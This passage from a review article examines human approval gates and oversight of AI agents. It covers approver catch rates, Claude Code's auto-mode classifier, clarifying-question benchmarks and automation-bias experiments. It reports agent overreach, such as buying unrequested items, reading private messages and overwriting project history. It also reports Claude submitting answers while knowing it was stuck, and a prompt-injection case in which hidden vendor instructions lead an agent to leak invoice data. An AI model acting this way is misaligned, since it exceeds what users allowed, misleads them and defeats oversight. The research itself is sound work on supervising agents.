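Liu and colleagues say that every mode received the same material at the stages it covered. If so, Step-by-Step received all of CoPilot's guidance at the six targeted stages, plus input at 17 others. Liu and colleagues suggest that these extra approvals added noise, but it is hard to see how approving a stage unchanged could lower a paper's score by two points. If approvals instead replaced some of the guidance, the experiment compared an expert who offers ideas with one who mostly approves the work, and the expert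 who offers ideas should do better on any schedule.

The sample is also small. CoPilot had seven acceptances, Step-by-Step had five, and Full-Auto had two. Fisher's exact test, which calculates how likely a gap at least this large would be by chance alone, gives p = 0.65 for CoPilot against Step-by-Step and p = 0.07 for CoPilot against Full-Auto. On matched topics, CoPilot scored 2.16 points higher than Step-by-Step, a large difference, but Liu and colleagues give no standard error for it.

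Results also vary a lot from run to run. In a separate experiment, Liu and colleagues ran Full-Auto three times on each of the ten topics and kept the best result. Mean quality was 5.62, compared with 4.03 for single runs, and three papers passed instead of two. This mean was higher than Step-by-Step's, even though no one gave input during the runs. A run costs about $3 to $15 in model usage, so repeating it may be cheaper than asking a researcher for 23 approvals, if a person or program can reliably pick the best paper.

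Even the number of interventions is uncertain. The results table gives 6 for CoPilot and 23 for Step-by-Step, but the text gives 19 and 29. CoPilot needed about a quarter as many interventions as Step-by-Step according to the table, but about two-thirds as many according to the text. Extra pauses and repeated stages might explain the higher numbers.

The quality scores also warrant some caution. In the cross-validation case, they came from the pipeline's own quality check, where CoPilot also receives input. Liu and colleagues evaluated the experiments alone more strictly, with two AI reviewers independently grading the code, its execution and the analysis on 25 topics. CoPilot scored 0.648 out of 1 and Full-Auto 0.596, a much smaller gain than the one in paper quality. About four-fifths of the gain on experiments came from the analysis of results, which fits the account of what late input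 repairs.

Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PaperClaw*, had Claude grade example papers from several research systems, including their own. AutoResearchClaw's examples got 4.3 out of 10. Ye and colleagues argue that human steering mainly helps the weakest runs, because a completed autonomous paper did nearly as well as a steered one, while a stalled autonomous draft scored 3.0. The evidence is weak because the two completed papers were on different topics, and their overall scores are 6.5 and 7.0 in the table but tied at 7.0 in the text. Ye and colleagues also report no steered version of the stalled draft, so they do not show that steering would have improved it.

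The evidence modestly supports a few gates, placed both before and after the experiment. Seven acceptances against two is a promising result for expert guidance, but the study does not establish that requiring approval at every stage does harm.

### Letting the system learn when to pause

AutoResearchClaw also has a feature called SmartPause, which estimates the system's uncertainty at each stage and pauses for the researcher's input if the estimate exceeds a threshold. The threshold depends on the researcher's past answers. For example, SmartPause pauses more often at experiment design if the researcher has often overruled the system there, and lets literature screening run if the researcher nearly always approves it. CoPilot includes these pauses, but Liu and colleagues did not test them separately.

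Pausing less often where people usually approve is sensible if their approvals reflect judgement, but approval rates alone can't show whether they do. If a person approves everything without reading it, SmartPause will stop requesting approval at the stages nobody was checking. It will then also get less feedback that could reveal the mistake.

An owner without the right expertise could cause the same problem. If the retailer's pricing specialist owned the database write and approved it every time, SmartPause would start treating that stage as one that needs no attention. Inserting a few deliberate errors at stages where reviewers rarely intervene would help show whether the work is good or the checking is poor, though it would use up some of the time the feature saves. Formal escalation rules instead weigh the expected harm from an error against the burden of interrupting someone.

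SmartPause also depends on the system being uncertain when it is likely to be wrong. Tests of agents that can ask for help show how often this condition is not met.

### Agents that decide when to ask

In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026) took 300 tasks that leading models could usually solve and removed some of the information or made it unclear. Half are programming tasks and half are database queries. Each task has three to five gaps, 1,131 in total. For example, one task is to count the "quick pit stops" in motor racing, with no definition of how short a quick stop is.

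The agent can ask a simulated human questions. A language model checks each question against a list of gaps in the task's information. If the question targets one of them, the model returns the missing information. Otherwise, it replies "irrelevant question". An agent has to resolve every gap to pass, and the designers discarded tasks that models could pass more than 5% of the time without asking.

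The table shows the share of tasks that each model solved in at least one of three attempts, first with all the information and then when it had to ask for what was missing. It also shows the share of gaps each model asked about.

| Model | Queries, full information | Queries, must ask | Gaps found | Programming, full information | Programming, must ask | Gaps found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
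| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 38% | 62% | 69% | 12% | 36% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 34% | 60% | 88% | 7% | 38% |
| GPT-5.4-Pro | 86% | 17% | 23% | 64% | 2% | 31% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 87% | 5% | 15% | 72% | 3% | 26% |

An agent could find more gaps by asking about everything, but it would waste the person's time. Elfeki and colleagues therefore combine precision, the share of questions that target a real gap, with recall, the share of gaps that the agent asks about:

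Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a task has five gaps and an agent asks 50 questions, four of which each uncover a different gap, its recall is 80% but its precision is only 8%. Its Ask-F1, the harmonic mean of the two, is therefore 14.5%. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score on database queries, at 62%, but the lowest of the four models on programming tasks, at 28%, because most of its questions there didn't uncover a gap.

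OpenAI's models usually missed the gaps and worked confidently from wrong assumptions, while Claude more often noticed that something was wrong. In 45% of the failures that a grading model classed as alignment problems, Claude recognized in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway. For SmartPause, this means the software has to both estimate uncertainty well and turn the estimate into a pause, without leaving that choice to the agent.

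Many gaps also appear only once the work has started. Claude Opus 4.6 found 63% of the gaps in the queries when it could inspect the database, but only 11% when it could read the task description and not the database. A person who approves a plan before anyone has opened the database may therefore be unable to see what the plan is missing.

Newer models ask much better questions. On Scale Labs' public leaderboard, *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Muse Wonder 1.0 scored 79.7 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 77.3 in early December 2026, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 38.3. The leaderboard does not label its measure, and Opus 4.6's score there is higher than its average pass rate of 25% in the paper, so the leaderboard scores are not directly comparable with the paper's results.

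Training can also improve this skill. Elfeki and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, with a reward of 0.3 for each question that found a gap and a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. The model also received a reward at the end based on the share of gaps it found. After training, it asked better questions and solved more tasks. Training on database queries also helped it with programming.

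Agents that are better at asking for missing information need fewer gates to supply it, but they still need gates on risky actions. The benchmark makes asking easier than it is at work, because its simulated human knows every answer and replies at once. An agent at the retailer would have to work out which of the analyst, the pricing specialist and the database owner knew the answer.

### How much the answers help

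*Magentic-UI* (2025) describes an agent system for web tasks that lets people edit its plan, take over its browser and approve risky actions. Its developers tested it on 162 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of questions for general AI assistants, with a language model playing the user. The simulated user commented on the plan, answered requests for help and gave a final answer if the agents had none.

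The agents solved 30.3% of the tasks on their own and 42.6% with a simulated user that ran on a stronger model. They solved 51.9% when the simulated user ran on the same model as the agents but had a human-written plan for each task. Knowledge of the particular task therefore helped more than greater general ability, which is encouraging for routing questions to people with the relevant expertise.

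The agents rarely asked for this help. They asked the informed user in 10% of tasks, about 1.1 times in each, and the stronger user in only 4.3%. But the informed user also supplied the final answer in 18% of tasks. If most of those answers were correct, they account for most of the gain of 21.6 percentage points. The human-written plans often contained the answer, and the simulated user revealed it in 6% of the tasks in which the agents produced the final answer. The experiment therefore shows more clearly that it helps to have someone who knows the answer than that it helps to ask at the right time.

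The developers also watched 12 people use the system for an hour each. Six thought adding an item to a shopping cart shouldn't require approval, while several wanted approval for payments. Three found it excessive to approve a new plan just after requesting the change themselves. Five wanted the system to ask more questions when a task was vague. These users seemed to want fewer gates on harmless actions and more requests for help, although a one-hour session can't show how their preferences would change with practice.

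One participant noticed that the agent was looking up aquarium prices on an unofficial website and decided to trust the result anyway. An approval gate would have helped only if this participant had been willing to refuse approval.

### A research sprint with real teams

*We Ran a Research Sprint with AI* (Sankaran and Banerjee, 2026) describes what researchers did with AI output when nobody had scripted their input. Twelve applied AI researchers at one organization formed three teams of four. Each team had 100 minutes to produce an empirical paper with Claude, ChatGPT and other tools, while a silent observer recorded what happened to the AI's output.

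The observers logged 33 interactions with the tools. Teams accepted one output unchanged and modified five, and the observers recorded no rejections. The log has no decision for the other 27. People may have evaluated those outputs privately, or the observers may have been too busy to record every decision. But a teammate would have had little evidence of which outputs someone had checked.

All three teams said they had trouble absorbing what the tools produced, and two said they moved on instead of checking quality. One team responded by banning AI from the design of its experiment. AutoResearchClaw places one of its three fixed gates at this same early stage.

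Decisions also lacked clear owners. Sankaran and Banerjee report that the research question was "silently delegated to Claude" in the first ten minutes. Everything later in the project depended on that choice, so a gate with a named owner might have helped there. They propose tools that record who owns each decision, and predict that teams using them would challenge more decisions while there was still time to change course. These teams might look less efficient during the session.

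Getting output to the right person was also a problem. Claude's summary of one team's hypothesis was full of unexplained acronyms, and some members couldn't follow it. Sankaran and Banerjee suggest sending AI output to the teammate with the relevant expertise and rewriting it so that this person can understand it, and an approval gate would need both steps.

Neither proposal has been tested. The sprint had no comparison group without AI and no independent scores for the papers, and the deadline alone could have caused many of the same problems. As a first experiment, Sankaran and Banerjee recommend giving teams a shared record of one another's AI work and fixed points for evaluating it together. They would compare these teams with others that have the same facilitation but ordinary tools.

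## How many bad actions human approvers stop

Nobody knows how many of the AI's mistakes the sprint teams let through, because nobody had marked which outputs were wrong. Several experiments from 2026 avoid this problem by planting bad actions or wrong results and counting how many of them human participants catch. The catch rates range from 14% to 76%.

### One dangerous command in a coding session

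The lowest rate comes from the largest experiment. Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study, in which they answered Claude Code's permission requests in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm.

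The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%, with a margin of error of about two percentage points either way. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved. It missed 116 commands, of which testers caught six. On these figures, putting a person behind the classifier would have added very little, raising the total caught from 937 to 943. People might read more carefully if they saw only the few requests that a classifier had passed to them, but this experiment did not test that.

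Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This looks like approval fatigue, but Anthropic does not say whether it randomized when the dangerous command appeared, so the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest all along. Fatigue can't be the main reason for the low overall rate, because five out of six testers approved the command even near the start.

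Anthropic published the trial to explain why it was making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the result. The setting was also artificial. The testers had no code of their own at risk, so they may have read less carefully than a developer whose production database could be damaged, but people who know they are being watched may also be more careful than usual. Anthropic does not report how many harmless requests the testers refused. If they refused a few percent of all requests regardless of content, they made some of the 143 blocks without recognizing the action as bad.

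The 89% also means that the classifier missed 11% of the commands, as the developer Simon Willison (2026) points out on his weblog, although he agrees that constant confirmation does not keep people safe. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the classifier missed 17% of a harder set of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" has not agreed to have the project's history overwritten.

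In an independent stress test with deliberately ambiguous requests, auto mode missed some of the actions that went too far (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring the Permission Gate*). Anthropic itself calls the switch to auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully, though the trial suggests that few people do.

### Approval in everyday use

Claude Code's usage records are much larger than the trial, but a refusal rate is not a catch rate. Users refuse 3% of requests for single actions and 39% of plans. Suppose a share b of requests are bad, users catch a share c of those, and they also refuse a share f of the good ones. Then:

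refusal rate = b × c + (1 − b) × f

A refusal rate alone doesn't show how many bad requests an approver catches. A perfect approver would refuse 3% of requests if 3% were bad. But an approver who caught only 13.6% of bad requests could also refuse about 3% overall, if one request in a thousand was bad and the approver refused 3% of the good ones for other reasons. The 39% figure for plans does at least show that users are willing to say no.

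The records also leave out actions that users have allowed to run without a prompt. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts. OpenAI found that a sizable minority of its internal users allowed every command beginning with "python", which lets an agent run almost any program it writes. OpenAI attributes careless approvals to a lack of expertise, fatigue or both.

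*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents and files, and finds that failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the user had approved a prompt that showed a command but not what it would do to the files. These counts show ways that review fails, but they can't be used to estimate how often it fails, because people are more likely to report an agent that destroyed their work than a prompt that saved it.

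Anthropic also compared harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had requested the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of auto mode sessions.

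This agrees with the trial, but it is weaker evidence. Users chose their own mode, and people who keep manual approval may do so because their work is riskier. The safety system may also have flagged different kinds of session in the two modes. Both percentages cover only flagged sessions, and most sessions are never flagged.

Records of code review show a similar change. In *Habituation at the Gate* (2026), people reviewing code written by AI agents approved more of it over time and wrote 28% fewer comments on it. Reviewers whose approval rose most also tended to cut their comments most (ρ = −0.556). The paper favors habituation over earned trust as the explanation, because a reviewer with good reason to trust an agent would approve more but inspect just as closely. That seems too strict, since a sensible reviewer would spend less time on an agent's next change if its last 50 were fine.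 Counting the defects in approved code would help distinguish habituation from earned trust.

### Rules that send the decision back

A person who is tired of prompts could decide once and let software apply the decision. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised a scripted assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant attempted 18 actions, and the day's tasks required 11 of them, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, actions that went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages and buying a $25 lounge pass.

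One group approved or refused every action. Another saw only the actions that a model had escalated. The last group wrote four rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

| | Approve every action | Automated review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
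| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach approved, share of prompts | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Overreach blocked, by people or rules | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Total time per person, including setup | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

The people who wrote their own rules blocked the least. Most of their rules only postponed the decision, since 114 of the 140 were set to "ask", 16 to "never" and 10 to "allow". Of the 245 overreach actions in this group, "never" rules blocked 31, "allow" rules let 15 through, and "ask" rules sent 199 to participants for approval. Participants approved 133 of those 199.

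One reason to choose "ask" is that spending, sending and deleting were broad categories that each included both required and unwanted actions. The "never" rules blocked 11 actions that the tasks required. The retailer's pricing specialist would have the same problem with a rule against cuts above 20% if a few of Friday's cuts should be larger.

But broad categories explain only part of this. Both actions involving private information were overreach, yet 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask" for that category. They were writing a rule for cases they hadn't seen yet. Before the simulated day, participants had answered "never" to examples of 56 actions that their "ask" rules later sent to a prompt. They still approved 24 of the 56 actions when prompted.

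It is less clear why this group approved more actions when prompted than the others did. People who chose "never" for a category saw no prompts for it, so those who did see prompts may already have been more permissive. That can't explain the whole difference, because even counting the automatic blocks, 60% of overreaching actions in this group went ahead, compared with 40% when people were asked about every action. Perhaps writing rules made people feel that the system already protected them. Yan did not test this, and the group's ratings of their own control were not reliably higher.

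After adjustment for the action and its position in the day, the group with rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the per-action approval group (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). It blocked 14.5 points less than the automated-review group (3.2 to 25.8), but this difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Yan recruited extra participants for the rules group alone after random assignment had ended. In the original randomized sample, the gap with per-action approval was 25 points, though only 16 people in that sample had written rules.

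Only the automated-review group had a model screening actions before people saw them. The model escalated all seven overreach actions and only three of the required ones, so most of the detection was already done, but people still approved nearly half of the overreach. The prompts described each action in plain language and recommended no answer. Anthropic's classifier instead blocks an action outright and has Claude look for another approach. If Yan's model had done the same, it would have stopped all of the overreach, along with three actions that the user needed.

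Participants may have been happy with some of the actions counted here as misses. Nobody had asked the assistant to phone the airport to confirm the flight, but 30 of the 34 people who had to review every action let it make the call. Excluding that action raises the group's catch rate from 59.6% to 67.6%.

### More evidence and slower decisions

An approver can read a request closely and still miss the problem if the evidence is outside the request. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is harmless. Only the file's history shows that it contains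 what the user wanted to keep private.

Hossain and colleagues compared four approval screens, each with 20 unpaid volunteers. Every volunteer judged 12 requests, half of them malicious, for a total of 960 decisions. The most detailed screen, the consequence ledger, quotes the user's original restriction, shows the exact action, and states the combined effect of that action and the steps before it, with links to the evidence. The approver then decides whether that effect breaks the restriction.

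| What the screen shows | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, user's restriction and full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts as a consequence ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Unsafe approvals were less than half as common with the ledger as with the simplest screen, but decisions took about twice as long. Most of the improvement came from adding facts. The log and the ledger contain the same facts in different arrangements, and it remains uncertain whether the ledger's arrangement reduces unsafe approvals further. The adjusted estimate was 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals with the ledger than with the log, with a 95% credible interval from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points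 more.

As the screens showed more information, the share of legitimate requests that volunteers refused also rose, from 8.3% to 14.2%. Whether the extra refusals and the extra 17 seconds are worth it depends on how often bad actions occur and how much harm they do.

The ledger did not help when a violation ran through several intermediate files. Volunteers approved 7 of 30 such requests with the log and 7 of 30 with the ledger. The ledger's statements were also correct by design, but the software that would have to produce them missed 7 of 120 violations in a separate test and gave no result for another 6. An approver who relies on a ledger with a missing line may be worse off than one who knows that the screen is incomplete.

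A better-organized record can make people more confident without improving their judgement. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 employees of a large technology firm to judge whether finished answers from Magentic-UI, a web agent system, were correct. Half of the answers were wrong. Each person judged some answers with the ordinary record of the agent's steps and others with a new screen that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, each linked to the evidence.

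The published averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers whether they used the new screen or the ordinary record. Those who caught a wrong answer took 230 seconds on average with the new screen and 271 seconds with the ordinary record. Overall accuracy was 77.1% with the new screen and 72.9% with the ordinary record, a difference of two judgements out of 48. The two extra correct judgements came from accepting good answers that people had rejected with the ordinary record.

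When people missed an error, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new screen and 3.6 with the old one. There were only 11 misses with each, so the size of this effect is uncertain. A plausible reason for it is that the new screen put a green check mark next to each requirement that the agent's record described as met, even if the record was wrong.

In an earlier exploratory study by the same researchers, people correctly judged 39% of wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's process, and 65% when they saw a list of requirements and assumptions. The tasks differed between the designs, so the two percentages aren't directly comparable. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process had looked reasonable. AWS recommends showing approvers the agent's reasoning. The risk that plausible reasoning may lead them to accept wrong answers is a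 reason to show the evidence for each claim next to it.

### Checks that miss the fault

In all of these experiments, a person might fail simply by not looking. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) recorded what people did when they had time to look and tools to test the work. Thirty-six programmers each did six short Python tasks with an agent that wrote the code. The code was correct in two tasks, had a defect that made the automatic checks fail in two, and had a silent defect in the other two, which broke one of the requirements but passed the checks. Participants could read, run and edit the code before handing it over. They were clearly responsible for checking it, though their role differed slightly from that of an approver because they had to repair a defect and not just refuse it.

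Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks (39%). In 79% of the tasks where they failed to fix it, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In 65 of the 71 tasks, the participant did more than the compulsory checks, but the problem was what they checked. In one task, the agent's code was supposed to total a customer's charges, but it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A test with a charge and an equal refund would reveal this error, because the total should be zero, but rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not.

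In 35 tasks, participants produced evidence that could expose the defect. They recognized the defect in 30 of these and fixed it in 26. Two more fixes came from other kinds of checking. Most failures therefore happened before participants had any useful evidence to interpret.

The time participants spent on a task was a better guide to whether they had fixed the silent defect than their confidence was. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed it and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, though part of that difference is the time it takes to repair the code. After participants saw the results of their first three tasks, the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. They checked about as often as before, but more of them recognized the defect. Feedback, practice or both may have helped.

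### Why the catch rates differ so much

The studies differ in several ways. The table shows the share of bad items that people stopped in each study and the conditions they worked under.

| Study | Bad items per person | What the person saw | Who took part | Stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1, after up to 50 or more prompts | A command | Professional testers | 13.6% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 2 silent defects in 6 tasks | Code they could run and edit | Programmers | 39% |
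| Hossain and colleagues, simplest screen | 6 of 12 | Short description | Volunteers | 45.0% |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | 4 of 8 | Answer and record of steps | Technology firm staff | 54% |
| Yan, every action | 7 of 18 | Plain-language description | People outside software | 59.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, ledger | 6 of 12 | Restriction, action and combined effect | Volunteers | 75.8% |

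The rarity of bad items is probably one of the main reasons. Someone who has already seen three suspicious requests expects a fourth. In Anthropic's trial, the tester had learned from every earlier request that requests were safe, and the dangerous one came only once.

Rarity also increases the number of legitimate requests held up for each malicious one stopped. With the ledger, volunteers stopped 75.8% of malicious requests and refused 14.2% of legitimate ones. At those rates, if half of 10,000 requests were malicious, approvers would stop about 3,800 bad actions and hold up about 700 good ones. If one request in a hundred were malicious, they would stop 76 bad actions and hold up about 1,400 good ones, or about 18 for every bad action stopped. An approver in that position would soon learn that most suspicions are wrong and start to demand stronger evidence before refusing, which would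 let more bad actions through. Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to be the dominant risk when violations are rare.

This remains an inference, because none of these studies varied only how often bad actions occurred. Dissanayake and colleagues provide the closest evidence, comparing silent defects at different distances from a visible failure. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after the failure, but only 1 of 11 when one task with correct code came in between. The second group had only six people, so the true drop could be much smaller, but the result suggests that a single success can be enough to make someone less vigilant.

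The number of prompts a person has already answered has only a limited effect on the catch rate, at least over short sessions. Yan's automated review cut the prompts from 18 to 10 without improving the catch rate. Only in Anthropic's experiment did people answer 50 or more prompts, and fatigue accounts for a fall of about 12 points there. The experiment's early rate of 17% differs from the rates in the other studies by much more than that.

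Part of that gap may come from what people thought their job was. Yan's participants and Hossain and colleagues' volunteers only had to judge requests, while Anthropic's testers were taking part in a coding study and each prompt interrupted them. The testers' position is more realistic, because an employee who is responsible for an approval gate usually has other work too.

What the screen shows strongly affects approvers who read it. In Hossain and colleagues' study, changing the screen raised the catch rate from 45% to 76% with the same kind of volunteers and the same requests. But more detail probably would not have helped most of Anthropic's testers, because the command they saw was already clearly dangerous. Some harmful requests also look harmless even to a careful reader. Willison describes a malicious software package whose instructions tell the agent to fetch some model files before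 running the tests. The command looks routine, but the package then steals the user's data.

Differences between the participants explain less. The professionals in Anthropic's trial did far worse than Yan's participants, who had no background in software, but the tasks were too different for this to show that expertise is useless. Comparing people within one study is a better way to see the effect of expertise.

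### Whether the right person was checking

In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, beginner programmers fixed 16.7% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The percentages are rough because participants rated their own skill, and only six were beginners and seven were advanced. The results still suggest that a gate's owner should know the subject of the decision, and that experience with the tool doesn't replace that knowledge.

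Less experienced participants were not correspondingly less confident. One participant understood what the code should output but didn't fully understand how it worked, and accepted it after running the test cases.

None of these experiments matched approvers to actions by expertise or named one approver from several possible ones. Each participant was the only person who could approve actions, and no colleague checked the same work. The duty to check was therefore as clear as a gate can make it, at least in the studies where judging was the whole task, yet people still let through from about a quarter to more than half of the bad actions. Naming an owner can't improve on that just by making the duty clear, but it might if the owner is chosen for knowing what to test. An experiment could check this by showing the same rare bad actions to an owner with the relevant expertise, an owner without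 it, and a group in which anyone may approve.

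## Who feels responsible and who is blamed

Older experiments come close to making this comparison. Since the 1990s, psychologists have put people in simulated cockpits, control rooms and inspection lines, given them an automated aid that sometimes fails, and varied who was responsible for catching the failures. Their results suggest that a duty to check has little effect by itself on how much people check, and that they check more when they expect someone to examine how well they checked.

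### Telling people to check

*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes experiments in which students flew simulated flights on a computer. They kept a target centred with a joystick, followed their position on a map and watched a set of gauges. An automated aid announced events and told them which button to press. The students knew that the map and gauges were always right and that the aid was sometimes wrong.

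In an experiment with 80 students, an aid that announced events and gave instructions failed to announce six of 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six, while students without it missed 0.18. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them, although the gauges or the map contradicted each one. Students who felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds, with correlations of 0.44 for missing events and 0.66 for following wrong instructions.

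Following a wrong instruction is much like approving a bad action, so the remedies Skitka tried next are relevant to approval gates. In an experiment with 144 students, Skitka told some that they could verify the aid's instructions and some that they had to. Others also learned about automation bias and how to avoid it. Half of the students saw the word "Verify" with every instruction, and some worked with a second crew member.

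Students told they could verify followed an average of 3.84 of six wrong instructions, and those told they must verify followed 3.31. Those taught about automation bias followed 2.59, the only reliable improvement. The "Verify" prompt and the second crew member made no detectable difference, and nothing reduced the number of missed events. Putting an owner's name beside a pending request is roughly equivalent to telling that person "you must verify", so it may have just as little effect.

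### Expecting to answer for the result

Holding people accountable has worked better, at least with students. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found that people made fewer errors of both kinds when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Both kinds of accountability reward checking. But a manager who asks the retailer's database owner only why 12 requests are still waiting gives the owner a reason to approve them quickly.

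Another experiment had 52 students identify targets in simulated combat with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. According to *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, the less reliable aid led to more errors, but not among students who were accountable for their performance.

The effect is harder to find in professionals. *Automation bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) found that making some pilots accountable in a flight simulation had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots may already feel so accountable that an experimenter can add little. Those who said they felt accountable did check the automation more, and *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) also found less automation bias among people who felt accountable. But careful people may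 be more likely to say they feel accountable, so a company can't assume that assigning accountability would have the same result.

An approval log only identifies the approver. It could work like the accountability in the student experiments only if approvers knew in advance that someone would compare their approvals with what happened afterwards.

### When two people share the check

If one inspector finds 70% of faults, two equally good inspectors working independently should find 91%, and three should find 97.3%. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, gives this calculation and explains that it often fails for people because they know someone else is checking, so they may put in less effort. Psychologists call this social loafing.

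In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016) studied shared responsibility for monitoring in a simulated chemical plant. Thirty-six people did two other tasks while monitoring an automated process, and could verify each of its 144 diagnoses by opening two raw readings. Some were solely responsible for the monitoring, while others believed they shared it with the person at the next workstation and that only the team's result would count.

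People who were solely responsible fully checked 112 of the 144 diagnoses on average (78%), while those who believed they had a partner checked 85 (59%). Counting every diagnosis that at least one member checked, pairs covered 125 on average (87%), which was not statistically significantly more than a single person (p = 0.18). Two people who each checked 78% independently would have covered about 95%. The second person may have helped, but the gain was only about half of what independent checking would have produced.

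People did not report this loss of effort. The two groups rated their motivation, sense of liability and own performance similarly. So if a company surveys its approvers and finds that they all feel responsible, it has learned little about how carefully they check.

Expecting individual feedback removed much of the loafing among people who shared a monitoring task. In the two experiments in *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018), people who shared the monitoring and expected only a team evaluation detected 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and the two partners together did no better than one person. People who expected individual feedback performed about as well as those working alone, and their teams did better than one person. *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring* reports an earlier experiment in which expecting individual feedback also reduced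 loafing.

These results support naming one owner, as some software teams do when they assign a code change to one reviewer, instead of letting any of ten colleagues approve. They also suggest that a gate can have two approvers without losing much effort if each gets feedback on their own decisions.

### When a machine has checked first

In many agent workflows, a person shares the checking with software. A coding agent writes a change, one or two reviewing agents examine it, and a person approves the result. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch studied a physical version of this arrangement in *Lean back or lean in?* (2023). Forty-two students searched images of circuit boards for defects. Some worked alone, while others received images on which a robot had apparently already marked the defects. The robot's marks were perfect for the first three-quarters of the session, and then it missed five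 defects.

People working alone found 4.2 of those five defects on average, and people working after the robot found 3.3. Both groups uncovered about the same area of the boards, took about the same time and felt equally responsible. The researchers think people who followed the robot looked at the defects without fully processing what they saw. If so, how long an approver kept a request open won't show whether they were paying attention.

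The evidence for this difference is modest. The published p-value of 0.029 appears to come from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.07. The robot also didn't inspect anything, because the experimenters had prepared its marks in advance.

The rates can still illustrate what might happen in a chain of reviewers. Suppose 100 of the retailer's proposed price changes are bad and a reviewing agent stops 95 of them. If the pricing specialist checked the other five as carefully as someone working alone, fewer than one would get through on average. If the specialist instead missed errors at the same rate as people working after the robot, 1.7 would get through, more than twice as many. The final human gate would then be less effective than it looks, but the workflow would still be far safer than one without the agent, where the specialist would let about 15 of the 100 through.

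Adding agents doesn't necessarily solve this. If they run on the same model, they are likely to miss the same things, yet three approvals on a screen may reassure the specialist more than one would.

The company could hide the agents' verdicts until the specialist has decided. In Cymek's 2024 experiments, pairs of people inspected images one after the other for rare targets. When the second inspector couldn't see the first one's marks, neither inspector reduced their effort. When the marks were visible, the second inspector spent less time searching but raised fewer false alarms. In both arrangements, pairs found more targets than people working alone. Hiding the verdicts therefore takes more time and probably leads to some unnecessary refusals, which may be worthwhile for a database write but not for correcting a typo on a product page.

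### Feeling less responsible for what software does

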